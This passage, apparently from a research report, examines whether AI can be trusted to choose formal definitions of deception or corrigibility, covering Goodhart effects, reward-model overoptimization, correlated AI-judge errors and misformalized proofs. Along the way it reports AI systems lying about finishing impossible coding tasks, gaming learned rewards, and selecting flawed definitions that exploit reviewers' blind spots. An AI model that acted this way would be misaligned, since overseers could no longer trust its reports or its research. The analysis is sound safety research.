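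Explicit checks could rank candidate definitions without further judgment if the checks were complete. A complete list is possible for sorting, but nobody has one for deception. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows how a sensible check can miss its target. He imagines a machine that steers events towards whatever outcome its user specifies. As a safeguard, it avoids any future in which the user presses a Regret Button. In the story, a burning beam falls on the user as they reach for the button. They never press it, so the outcome passes the check. A designer could add a rule about falling beams, and further rules about how to apply that one, but Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. At some point someone has to judge how a rule applies.

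AI agents can avoid this problem when people have already made the judgments. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that repair faults in other models. Public benchmarks such as MASK, a test for deception, measure their success, so the agents' opinions about deception don't decide whether a repair has worked. But the people who wrote the benchmark had to decide what counts as deception, and a definition search would delegate that decision to AI.

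The circle is not a logical fallacy, because people can use a concept long before they can define it. Anyone can recognize a sorted list without a formal definition, and an AI that could recognize deception in the same way might help to define it exactly. But the resulting guarantee would have no support independent of the AI's judgment. Suppose a theorist has proved that a system meets a definition of honesty and is 90% sure that the definition is adequate. The theorist can then be 90% sure that the system is honest, but if that confidence in the definition rests on an AI's word, so does the guarantee. This is most troubling when the AI that chose the definition is the one whose honesty is in doubt. A future trustworthy AI can't supply the instructions needed to build it, because it doesn't exist yet.

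### The client who cannot judge the expert

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) makes this argument about any alignment research that people could not do themselves. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains why nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. If Byrnes is right about manipulation, someone who asks for a definition of corrigibility under which an AI informs people without ever affecting what they want may be asking for something similarly impossible.

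Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle to delegating this kind of work. At best, the expert ignores the incoherent parts of the request and does something useful. But a well-meaning expert can misjudge what the client wanted, and an unscrupulous one can deliver something that looks right and hide its faults. Sometimes both sides wrongly believe they have understood each other.

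In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. The model continues the text as a web page might, so its answer has nothing to do with whether anyone will be happy. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and reports, correctly, that it is only predicting text. Their boss hears that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and decides to trust the answer. Nobody has lied, but the check for deception didn't establish whether the answer was reliable. Developers now train models to answer questions, so this mistake is dated, but Wentworth expected the real ones to be subtler.

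An ignorant client also has trouble telling an expert from a pretender. Wentworth quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who said that people with bad taste can't hire a good designer, because they can't judge a portfolio and design awards mostly follow fashion. AI developers make a similar choice when they decide which behaviour to reward in training. If they can't tell expert writing about alignment from a plausible imitation, they will sometimes reward the imitation, and the model will then produce more of it.

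Worse still, the client often doesn't notice the failure. Engineers usually make progress by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, so iteration doesn't help when nothing appears to go wrong. Formal definitions are especially vulnerable to this because theorists could spend years proving theorems from an inadequate definition of honesty, and Lean would accept every proof.

Better tools can help a little. Wentworth recalls an aircraft whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side, so pilots coming in to land kept retracting the gear by accident. Someone solved the problem by attaching a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever. But whoever added the wheel knew which mistake to prevent, and people building tools for judging definitions would also need to know which mistakes people make about them.

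His remedy is therefore for the client to understand more. Even partial understanding helps, since a boss who had thought about other ways for AI to fail would be somewhat more likely to notice the mistake in the language-model example. He advises anyone who hopes to delegate alignment to AI to study the subject directly and to concentrate on what will still hold for systems much smarter than people. For a definition search, this would mean that theorists keep working on honesty and corrigibility by hand, because someone who has found counterexamples to five definitions is better prepared to find one to a sixth. Holden Karnofsky, who is more optimistic about automation, agrees in the comments that people should do alignment research now, partly to be better able to automate it later.

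Other commenters object that the argument would also rule out delegation that works. Jonathan Paulson points out that Boeing makes planes even though its chief executive could not design a modern one, and says people can often be confident that work is right without being able to do it. Wentworth replies that delegation succeeds mainly where the work is fairly standardized and experts can spot each other's mistakes. Placebos easily fool patients, for example, but other doctors have at least a rough idea of what should work. Definitions of corrigibility are not standardized, and the experts disagree about them. Another commenter mentions interactive proofs from theoretical computer science, which let a weak checker verify the answers of a much more powerful solver. Wentworth answers that such results start from a formally specified problem, so nobody has to ask "does the spec actually match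 what we want?", which is the only question when choosing definitions.

### Understanding and being guided by it

Relying on an AI's judgment of what people mean requires trusting that the AI understands what they mean and that this understanding guides what it selects, and either can fail without the other.

Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that nobody has ever reported a fault in a certain heater. This is true, because the heater went on sale that morning. Most people would call the remark deceptive. Now suppose an AI system has to choose a definition of deception, and it chooses a narrow one, which covers only statements the speaker believes to be false, over a broad one, which also covers true statements chosen to create a false belief.

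The AI may have chosen this definition because it doesn't understand deception. It picks the definition that best fits its idea of deception, but that idea covers only lies. Researchers can discover this by asking it about the heater, because it will answer that the assistant was honest.

The AI may instead understand the concept. When asked about the heater, it says that the assistant deceived the customer, and it answers every similar question correctly. But its developers rewarded it for definitions that led to finished proofs, and proofs are easier with the narrow definition, so it selects that one. The researchers receive the same wrong definition as before, but this time questioning the AI doesn't expose the error. They would have to find the counterexample themselves, or notice that the AI's choice conflicts with its own answers.

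This can happen even if the AI isn't plotting anything. Bowkis and colleagues expect misleading research even without deliberate sabotage, and they cite tests in which GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. A system can represent the facts correctly and still output something else if its training rewarded doing so.

An early proposal from a forum debate about alignment has both problems. One participant suggested that an AI propose a definition, list objections, revise the definition to meet them and keep the version with the fewest or weakest objections. An opponent asked how this would work for the word "reason". When someone says "I want to be happy", the reason might be an unfulfilling life, a dead-end job, a shortage of endorphins or the speaker's fingers pressing certain keys. The participant offered a definition in terms of psychological, philosophical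 and biological motivating factors. That definition excludes the key presses but seems to include the endorphins, which the opponent had also meant as a doubtful case.

Before counting objections can be mechanical, someone must decide which are valid, which are duplicates, and how serious each one is. The narrow definition of deception has one large fault, missing cases like the heater, while the broad one is open to a dozen quibbles about what counts as creating a belief. A plain count therefore favours the narrow definition. Weighting the objections by seriousness would correct this, but the AI would be setting the weights.

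Finally, the opponent argued that an aligned AI would make the procedure unnecessary and that nobody should trust a misaligned one to carry it out. This overlooks systems that might be reliable enough to suggest definitions but not to choose among them unsupervised. The proposer answered that an AI doesn't need to be aligned to write good definitions, any more than it does to hold a conversation. That is probably true, but an AI that can find a good definition might still not select it when its training favours another.

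### What language models already understand

Language models have become very good at interpreting words in their ordinary sense, which might seem to remove most of the difficulty. Barnett (2023) made a similar argument about GPT-4 in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, responding to Yudkowsky, Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long warned that human values are too complicated to write down. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building but forgets to specify that she should be alive and unhurt. Barnett observed that GPT-4 generally does what people intend rather than what they literally ask.

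Barnett distinguishes three achievements: an AI that understands human values, an explicit function that people can consult about the value of any outcome, and an AI that cares about the values the function expresses. He thinks MIRI's researchers had expected the function to be hard to obtain, and that GPT-4 was well on the way to providing one, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as sound as an ordinary person's. He does not argue that GPT-4 cares about human values. According to him, MIRI's researchers reply that getting an AI to care was always the hard part.

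A model of this kind could greatly help a definition search by classifying a million described cases as deceptive or not, which no panel could do. The search could then keep the definitions that agree with the model's classifications. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, so trusting their grasp of everyday words is more reasonable than it was in 2023.

But the search would still depend on the model's judgment, even if that judgment were excellent. Suppose the model agrees with people on 99.9% of the million cases. An adequate definition will disagree with the model on a thousand cases, and a definition that reproduces all the model's mistakes will rank higher. In the extreme case, a theorist could define a deceptive act as any act that a particular model labels deceptive. This counts as a formal definition because the model can be run as a program. It would be exactly as adequate as the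 model is reliable, and theorists could prove very little about it.

Barnett considers it unreasonable to hold an AI's judgment to a higher standard than ordinary human judgment. That seems fair for an assistant that people can correct as they go. The argument is weaker for a definition that theorists fix once and then apply to designs and situations nobody has considered.

It is also harder to tell how well a model grasps a concept than how well a person does. Someone who can define a haiku can almost certainly recognize one, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few predictable ways. This makes it possible to choose a set of questions that no person who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly, which Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call a "keystone" in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Passing such a test is good evidence that a model understands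 the concept only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and they defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, the models failed about 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example of it. They also misclassified more than a quarter of the examples they were shown, compared with the half expected from guessing. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognized that they didn't rhyme. These models are long out of date, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the reasoning about tests still applies. A hundred correct answers about deception are weaker evidence of understanding from an AI than from a person, unless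 researchers know how the AI tends to go wrong.

### Whether human theorists deserve more trust

Human theorists choose definitions by their own judgment, and other people have to trust them. Byrnes makes the related point, in a comment on Wentworth's post, that if people are too ill-informed to recognize a good solution to alignment, then research by people is doomed too, and the argument gives no reason to prefer it. Wentworth answers that people who want to delegate the problem are usually trying to avoid its hard parts, so they understand it less well than people who try to solve it. This claim about who tends to delegate doesn't apply to a team of experienced theorists who use AI to extend their own search.

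Human and AI judgments differ in one way that is specific to definitions. A competent speaker who judges that the remark about the heater was deceptive also gives a little evidence about what "deceptive" means, because the people who use the word determine its meaning. An AI's verdict is evidence only to the extent that it tracks theirs. A single theorist can still use the word in an unusual way, and one who wants to preserve a favourite theorem has a motive to do so.

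Bowkis and colleagues give more general reasons to expect that research mistakes made by AIs will be harder to catch than those made by people. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The remaining errors may also be unlike anything a person would do. For example, an agent might save a test for secret scheming in a file named `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share blind spots, so their agreement about a definition provides little assurance that it is right. And the agents may produce more work than people can read, some of it based on concepts that people find hard to follow.

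A particular concern is what happens when agents start to choose their own measures of success. At present, people devise a measure and agents try to score better on it. If an agent devises a measure with a hidden flaw, all later work that optimizes for that measure inherits the flaw. In the same way, every theorem that uses an inadequate definition inherits its inadequacy.

Human science has made large mistakes of this kind and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to recover, because the experiment that exposes an overoptimistic safety assessment could be the release of a dangerous system. This is a reason to demand more of any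 definition, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The case against AI in particular rests on the claim that its errors are harder to detect, which Bowkis and colleagues support mostly with plausible mechanisms rather than direct comparisons with human researchers.

An AI is easier to examine than a person in one respect. Researchers can ask the same model about ten thousand slightly different cases, more than any human theorist would be willing to answer, and check its answers for inconsistencies.

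### Trust in small steps

The circle might also be harmless if each stage needed only a little trust. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) suggests starting with research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, then using a large amount of it to help automate the conceptual work safely. Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Wentworth's post, similarly thinks people could benefit from delegation if they move one step at a time, reflect at length on what the AI proposes, and have strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build. She warns that a reckless laboratory could instead ask its own AI about alignment and carry out whatever overconfident plan it suggests.

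AI systems could begin by defining concepts like sorting, where people recognize a wrong answer at once. They could then move on to concepts like information leakage, where the right definition took expertise to find but experts now agree on it, and attempt deception only after that. Each success would be evidence for trusting the AI with a slightly harder concept, much as people learn whom to trust. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity as long as people can recognize a failure at every stage.

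However, small risks accumulate. If each of ten stages has a 95% chance of containing no undetected error, and the stages are independent, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If people later catch and repair half of those errors, the chance rises to about 78%. So the plan depends heavily on how often people notice mistakes later, and Wentworth expects an ignorant client to miss them.

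The last step, to defining deception, is also a large one. A good record on sorting and leakage shows that an AI can find definitions that people can recognize as right. Bowkis and colleagues point out that directly measuring whether a skill carries over to a harder task requires some way to evaluate performance on that task. The AI's earlier successes would therefore justify trusting its definition of deception only if people could predict how its skill generalizes, or could tell a good definition of deception from a bad one.

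## How searching against adequacy checks selects wrong definitions

Picking the candidate with the best score favours candidates whose scores overstate their adequacy, no matter who does the ranking. This happens even if the AI has no bad intentions, and the overstatement tends to grow with the size of the search. The economist Charles Goodhart described something similar in 1975, when he wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. In a *Goodhart effect*, a measure loses its link to what it is meant to measure because people or programs select things that score well on it. In a definition search, the measure is a candidate's score on the adequacy checks, which is meant to measure its adequacy.

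Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The paper covers regulators and metrics of every kind, but each mechanism has a version for definitions.

### Four ways a check loses its link to adequacy

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Taller people tend to be better players, but the tallest person available is rarely the best. For definitions, the noise might be an expert's mood, or which worked examples happened to be in the test set. A definition with a top score is probably both good and lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this. It is also the easiest variant to handle, because Bayesian statistics provides a way to estimate how much to discount a high score.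 But if all the scores are equally noisy, discounting them doesn't change the ranking, so the lucky definition still ranks first.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the link between proxy and target. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its designers planned for, so its readings stop predicting damage when the damage is worst. Suppose a theorist defines an honest answer as one that the listener would still endorse after a day's thought. This works fairly well in ordinary conversation, because people often see through lies when they think them over. But an AI that could predict a listener's reflections in detail might find false answers that the listener would still endorse. Such answers don't come up in ordinary conversation, so the definition passes its checks. It fails later, when developers train a capable system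 to satisfy it, whereas a true name, in Wentworth's sense, would still hold.

*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone produces the measure directly, without the thing that used to produce it. An elegant theorem about a new definition used to be good evidence that its author understood the concept, because both the definition and the theorem came from years of thinking about it. A program that searches for definitions with elegant theorems can find them without understanding the concept. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of failure to a teacher who trains pupils in taking tests. The pupils' scores on two different tests may both rise, but each score then predicts the other less well. Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness is especially vulnerable, since a machine prover can count how many general laws a definition supports, and a search can then maximize the count. Theorems that people wrote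 down beforehand as necessary consequences still have some value, because they rule out any definition that violates them.

A score can rise without any improvement in the ability it is meant to measure. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports training a legal reasoning model with a reward for surface features of its text. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true measure of success stayed near zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a prompt change that raised a model's score for explaining software defects from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had picked up the expected vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying the defects.

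*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party that pursues its own goal, knowing how it will be measured. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly apocryphal, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. An AI system that developers reward for getting definitions past a panel is in the breeders' position. It might learn that the panel tests every definition of deception on spoken remarks but hardly ever on strategic silence. A definition that ignores silence is simpler and has neater theorems, so the system would propose that one, even if it didn't intend to mislead anybody.

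### When nearly all the candidates are wrong

Suppose 1 candidate definition in 1,000 is adequate, and a check passes every adequate candidate and 1% of the others. Few real tests of a difficult concept would be this accurate. The adequate candidate passes, but so do about ten of the 999 inadequate ones, so only about 1 in 11 (9%) of the definitions that pass is adequate.

A second check of the same quality helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first's. It passes the adequate candidate and, on average, 0.1 of the ten inadequate ones that passed the first check, which raises the adequate share to 91%. But if half of the first check's false passes come from a blind spot that the second check shares, five inadequate candidates are certain to pass both checks, and each of the other five has a 1% chance of passing the second.

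| Checks applied to 1,000 candidates | Adequate ones that pass | Inadequate ones that pass | Share adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| One | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Two, independent | 1 | 0.1 | 91% |
| Two, sharing half their false passes | 1 | 5 | 17% |

Adding more checks that miss the same errors helps almost not at all. After a hundred of them, five inadequate definitions would still pass for each adequate one, so about 17% of the definitions that pass would be adequate, the same share as before.

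The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that attempt a problem repeatedly until an automatic check accepts an answer. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the probability that an accepted answer is wrong as

```
(1 − α) · ε / ρ
```

where α is the share of attempts that are correct, ε the chance that a wrong attempt passes, and ρ the share of all attempts that pass. With the numbers above, this is 0.999 × 0.01 / 0.011, or 91%. The more attempts a model needs before one passes, the more likely it is that the pass is false. When human experts re-examined accepted answers to mathematics problems, they found this pattern, and AI judges underestimated how many of the answers were wrong. So a definition of deception that passes after 10,000 failures deserves more suspicion than a definition of sorting that passes at the first attempt, even if the two faced equally strict checks.

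*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied programming tasks, where code can pass its tests and still contain subtle bugs. It found that if accepting a faulty program does harm, the best number of attempts is finite and low, even when computing is free. The model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false passes are more likely on the harder tasks that remain. A weak model therefore cannot match a strong one simply by making more attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses three sets of programming problems to replicate the link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false passes.

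It therefore matters a great deal how often checks share blind spots, and the measurements for AI judges are discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if both were accurate overall or if they came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Taking each judge from a different company may not help, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one.

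Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study covered only two decision models, and some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human graders. All four studies had AI systems answer questions or grade ordinary answers. Nobody has measured how often AI judges miss the same flaws in formal definitions, so the example's figure of one half is only an illustration.

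The AI that proposes a definition can also share a blind spot with the AI that checks it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a procedure for economic theory in which one AI system proposes results and another attacks them. Its author warns that a flawed lemma would go undetected if both systems accepted it.

False passes can also accumulate. If a search stores the definitions that pass and builds new candidates from them, an inadequate definition of "belief" becomes part of later definitions of "deception" and "manipulation". *NOVA* (2026) analyses this loop for AI-driven discovery in general and finds that retained errors can shift what the system generates next, so that it repeats them.

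### How much of a high score is quality

Many checks give a score instead of a pass or a fail. If each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best score among 1,000 candidates averages about 4.6. About 2.3 of that is quality, and the rest is error. The highest true quality among the candidates averages about 3.2, but the candidate that has it usually doesn't get the top score.

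The half comes from a general formula. For normal quality *X* and independent normal error *Z*, both with mean 0, the expected quality of a candidate with score *s* is

```
E[X | X + Z = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))
```

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation of the error were 3 instead of 1, the winner's score would average about 10.3, of which only 1.0 would be quality. A noisier check thus produces more impressive winning scores and worse winners.

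In this model, more searching always helps. The best of a million candidates scores about 6.9 on average, of which 3.4 is quality. Making the search a thousand times larger has raised the winner's quality by 1.1, and a theorist who halves every score will not be misled about how good the winner is on average. If every adequacy check behaved like this, Goodhart effects would waste effort but do little harm.

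The winner's quality depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*² for every *x* above 1. Among 1,000 candidates, the largest error is typically around 30 or 40, well above the second largest. Quality still follows the bell curve and hardly ever exceeds 4. The candidate with the largest error therefore almost always wins, and because error and quality are independent, its quality is that of a candidate drawn at random.

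Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of candidates scoring above a threshold falls back to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. If the error is light-tailed enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality above the threshold grows without limit instead. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

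Definitions can easily have errors of this kind, because one flaw can add a very large amount to the score. Suppose a check counts how many expected theorems of the form "every corrigible system has property P" follow from a candidate definition. A definition of "corrigible" that no system could satisfy implies all of them, however many there are, because no corrigible system exists to serve as a counterexample. A theorist who notices this can require every definition to come with an example of something that satisfies it. The search will then favour another flaw, perhaps a definition that only a switched-off computer satisfies. Capping the score limits how much any one flaw can add, but flawed candidates can still tie with good ones at the cap.

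Even well-behaved errors can be harmful if the check is noisier for bad candidates than for good ones. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that in such cases a large enough search can do worse than picking at random. Suppose half the candidates have quality +1 and errors with standard deviation 1, and half have quality −1 and errors with standard deviation 2, perhaps because they are vague and graders interpret them differently. Good candidates then outnumber bad ones by about three to one among those scoring 1, but bad candidates outnumber good ones by about seventeen to one among those scoring 5.

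A small trial may not reveal any of this. Gui and colleagues show that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores stays practically invisible until the search considers about 1/δ candidates. If 1 candidate in 10,000 is flawed but scores far too high, a trial with 100 candidates has a 1% chance of including one. A search over 100,000 will almost certainly include several and choose one of them.

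### What happened when researchers optimized against learned scores

The closest experimental evidence comes from *reward models*, AI models that learn from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers someone would prefer. Developers use reward models' scores to train language models, much as a definition search might use a score learned from expert verdicts.

The classic measurements are from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human verdicts would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. The researchers used its verdicts to train smaller proxy models and then optimized against a proxy, either by generating *n* answers and keeping the one it scored highest, or by reinforcement learning. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square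 root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far optimization has moved the answers from their original distribution. The gold score *R* closely followed

```
best of n:                R(d) = d · (α − β · d)
reinforcement learning:   R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)
```

where α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-*n* selection the peak is at *d* = α/2β, and any further selection lowers the true score. The researchers fitted this curve to searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

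Normally distributed errors alone cannot explain the fall, because the true score would then always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of the answers in its training data but not of extremely long ones. They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and they warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

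Later work describes a less uniform pattern. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the peak the "hacking threshold" and develops methods for stopping near it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* explains that this analysis allows for four shapes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a recovery. An imperfect proxy doesn't guarantee a decline. For example, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. Whether a decline occurs depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimization selects.

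Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply something that Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly, the effect of the amount of preference data. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

```
√( min( log M, K ) )
```

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the KL divergence. They tested the dependence on *M* with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the curve fitted very well. If the same law applied to definitions, its implications would be severe. Doubling the gain means multiplying log *M* by four, so if 1,000 expert comparisons support some improvement over a random candidate, doubling it would take about a trillion. The law also implies that there is little point in ranking many more candidates than there are comparisons to learn from.

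Actual declines seem to be uncommon in small searches. Gui and colleagues examined 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in the code-writing task. With one of those models, accuracy peaked at the best of two answers. With three others, choosing the best of 32 was 8 to 17 percentage points less accurate than choosing at random. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models and found mostly light ones. However, several of their theorems assume that errors are independent of quality, which they think is probably not true in practice.

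These results suggest that a modest search against a decent check usually helps. They are less reassuring about definitions, because the experiments that tracked true quality relied on an independent standard, such as a gold model or a known correct answer, which let researchers see the true score fall while the proxy score rose. A theorist searching for a definition of deception has no such standard and would see only the proxy score rise. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their experiment, which leaves out any mismatch between people's judgments and what they really want.

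### Persuasive proposals that are wrong

Expert review seems like a natural safeguard, since experts could study the winning definition for as long as they liked. In 2022, alignment researchers debated how much this would achieve. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system just aligned enough to speed up alignment research. Wentworth objected in the comments that optimizing for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer.

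Another commenter put illustrative numbers on this. Of all possible 10,000-bit texts, perhaps 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A system that picks a promising-looking proposal at random has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of picking a correct one. It needs another 100 bits of selection for correctness, which selecting harder for appearance can't provide.

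Someone asked whether all those persuasive texts would still persuade a leading researcher such as Paul Christiano after he studied one for a week, or would only pass a quick evaluation during training. The reply was that the number probably shrinks with time. There might be 2³⁰⁰ that pass in a training loop, 2²⁵⁰ after a day of Christiano's attention, 2²⁰⁰ after a month and 2¹⁵⁰ after five years. Even then, there would be 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, persuasive proposals for every correct one.

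These numbers are guesses, and a count of possible texts gives the chance of success only for a system that picks among them at random. The commenter who proposed the numbers recognized this, and added that people who honestly look for the truth reach only a tiny part of the space, most of it correct. Wentworth defended the counting argument on the general ground that being good is a complicated requirement beyond looking good, and that in a large space each such requirement cuts the number of possibilities exponentially. His opponent answered that the same argument applies to people. If it were decisive, nearly everything that human researchers write to convince each other would be persuasive and wrong, which is at most partly true. The opponent suggested that it would be more informative to imagine delegating the work to sociopathic humans.

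Wentworth replied that people can inspect the process behind their own proposals as well as the result. People also find it harder to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. He expects an AI to reason so differently from people that it could more easily fake a train of thought they can follow than actually reason that way.

The two sides then found that they disagreed about how much the quality of evaluation matters. Wentworth's opponent accepted that fooling people is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but he thought that with long evaluations and well-informed critics looking for flaws, doing good work soon becomes easier. Leike, who took a middle position, thought it unlikely that unaided people could reject every bad proposal, but was fairly optimistic about people with AI assistance. He also noted that wrongly rejecting good proposals matters much less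 than accepting bad ones, because the system can always generate more proposals.

The counting argument is probably weaker for definitions than for ten-page proposals. A definition may be only a few lines long, so there are far fewer possible definitions, and experts can examine every clause. This advantage shrinks if the definition relies on hundreds of earlier ones that nobody has examined as closely.

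### When the worry is weak

A small search is much safer, especially if the candidates are good to begin with. Suppose experienced theorists, with or without AI help, propose ten definitions, and each has a 1 in 5 chance of being adequate. Of the definitions that pass the check, 96% would then be adequate, up from 9% in the earlier example. A flaw that affects 1 candidate in 1,000 would appear among the ten only 1% of the time, compared with 63% in a search of 1,000. But searching only ten candidates gives up most of what automation offered.

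There may also be a useful middle range between a tiny search and an exhaustive one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, making a fixed objective defined by outcomes safe for an extremely capable AI agent would require an impractical amount of information about what people want. But limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. Their theorem is most relevant to a chosen definition that developers later use as a training target, and it suggests that an imperfect definition may be good enough for a system of limited ability.

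Independent checks are the best protection against false passes. In the earlier example, adding a second independent check raises the share of adequate definitions among those that pass from 9% to 91%, and a third would raise it to 99.9%. The judges can be imperfect, but their mistakes must be unrelated, which is harder to arrange with AI judges than with one check by proof and another by experiment.

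Training the generator on the checks can raise the false-pass rate. The 1% rate was for candidates that nobody had tailored to the check. If the generator learned to exploit a blind spot in the check with half of its candidates, about 500 inadequate definitions would pass for each adequate one, and the adequate share of passing definitions would drop from 9% to 0.2%. One commenter on Leike's post suggested avoiding this by training AI to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding it for good evaluations. Its proposals would then contain roughly the mistakes that people already make, which reviewers know how to look for.

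A theorist can easily keep a particular list of test cases out of training, but it is harder to keep a model from learning what impresses reviewers. Developers already train general-purpose models on people's approval, so a model may have learned a good deal about this before any search for definitions begins.

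## Evidence from AI systems that write or prove formal statements

Nobody knows how often AI systems write inadequate definitions of honesty, because there is no agreed definition to compare theirs with. Mathematicians and programmers usually do know what a formal statement should mean, so they can count the statements that mean something else, which mathematicians call *misformalizations*. AI systems that search for proofs have found many of them, sometimes by solving a different problem from the one intended.

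### Proofs of the wrong problem

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues more than 1,200 problems from Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Erdős published number 124 in 1997, and it had no known solution when Boris Alexeev gave it to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, in late November 2025. Within hours, Aristotle produced a complete proof in Lean.

The problem starts from a few whole numbers, called bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. They must be chosen so that if we subtract 1 from each and add up the reciprocals, the total is at least 1 (here ½ + ⅓ + ⅙ = 1). We then list all the powers of every base, counting 1 as a power of each, which gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. The question is whether every large enough number is a sum of entries from this list, using each entry at most once.

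It is, and the proof is short. Let *N* be any entry. The powers of a base *d* that are smaller than *N* add up to at least (*N* − 1)/(*d* − 1), so over all the bases they add up to at least *N* − 1. Each entry is therefore at most 1 more than the sum of the earlier ones. By Brown's criterion, a known result, this is enough to reach every whole number.

The proof works only if the 1s are included. An earlier version of the problem, from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors, leaves them out, along with all powers below any chosen exponent. Each base's total then falls short by a fixed amount, and the proof fails. In Nguyễn's thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), on the Lean community's chat forum, Bloom wrote that Aristotle had solved the easier version but had apparently not addressed the harder one. He wondered whether Erdős had simply miswritten the problem in 1997, though he called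 this pure speculation. The 1996 paper never mentions that the easier version has an easy proof, which Bloom took as weak evidence that Erdős and his co-authors had overlooked it.

Aristotle's proof correctly proves the statement Erdős published, but that statement may not be what he meant. The Lean version also had an unintended extra hypothesis. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection of Lean statements that Alexeev used, Aristotle's proof happened not to need it.

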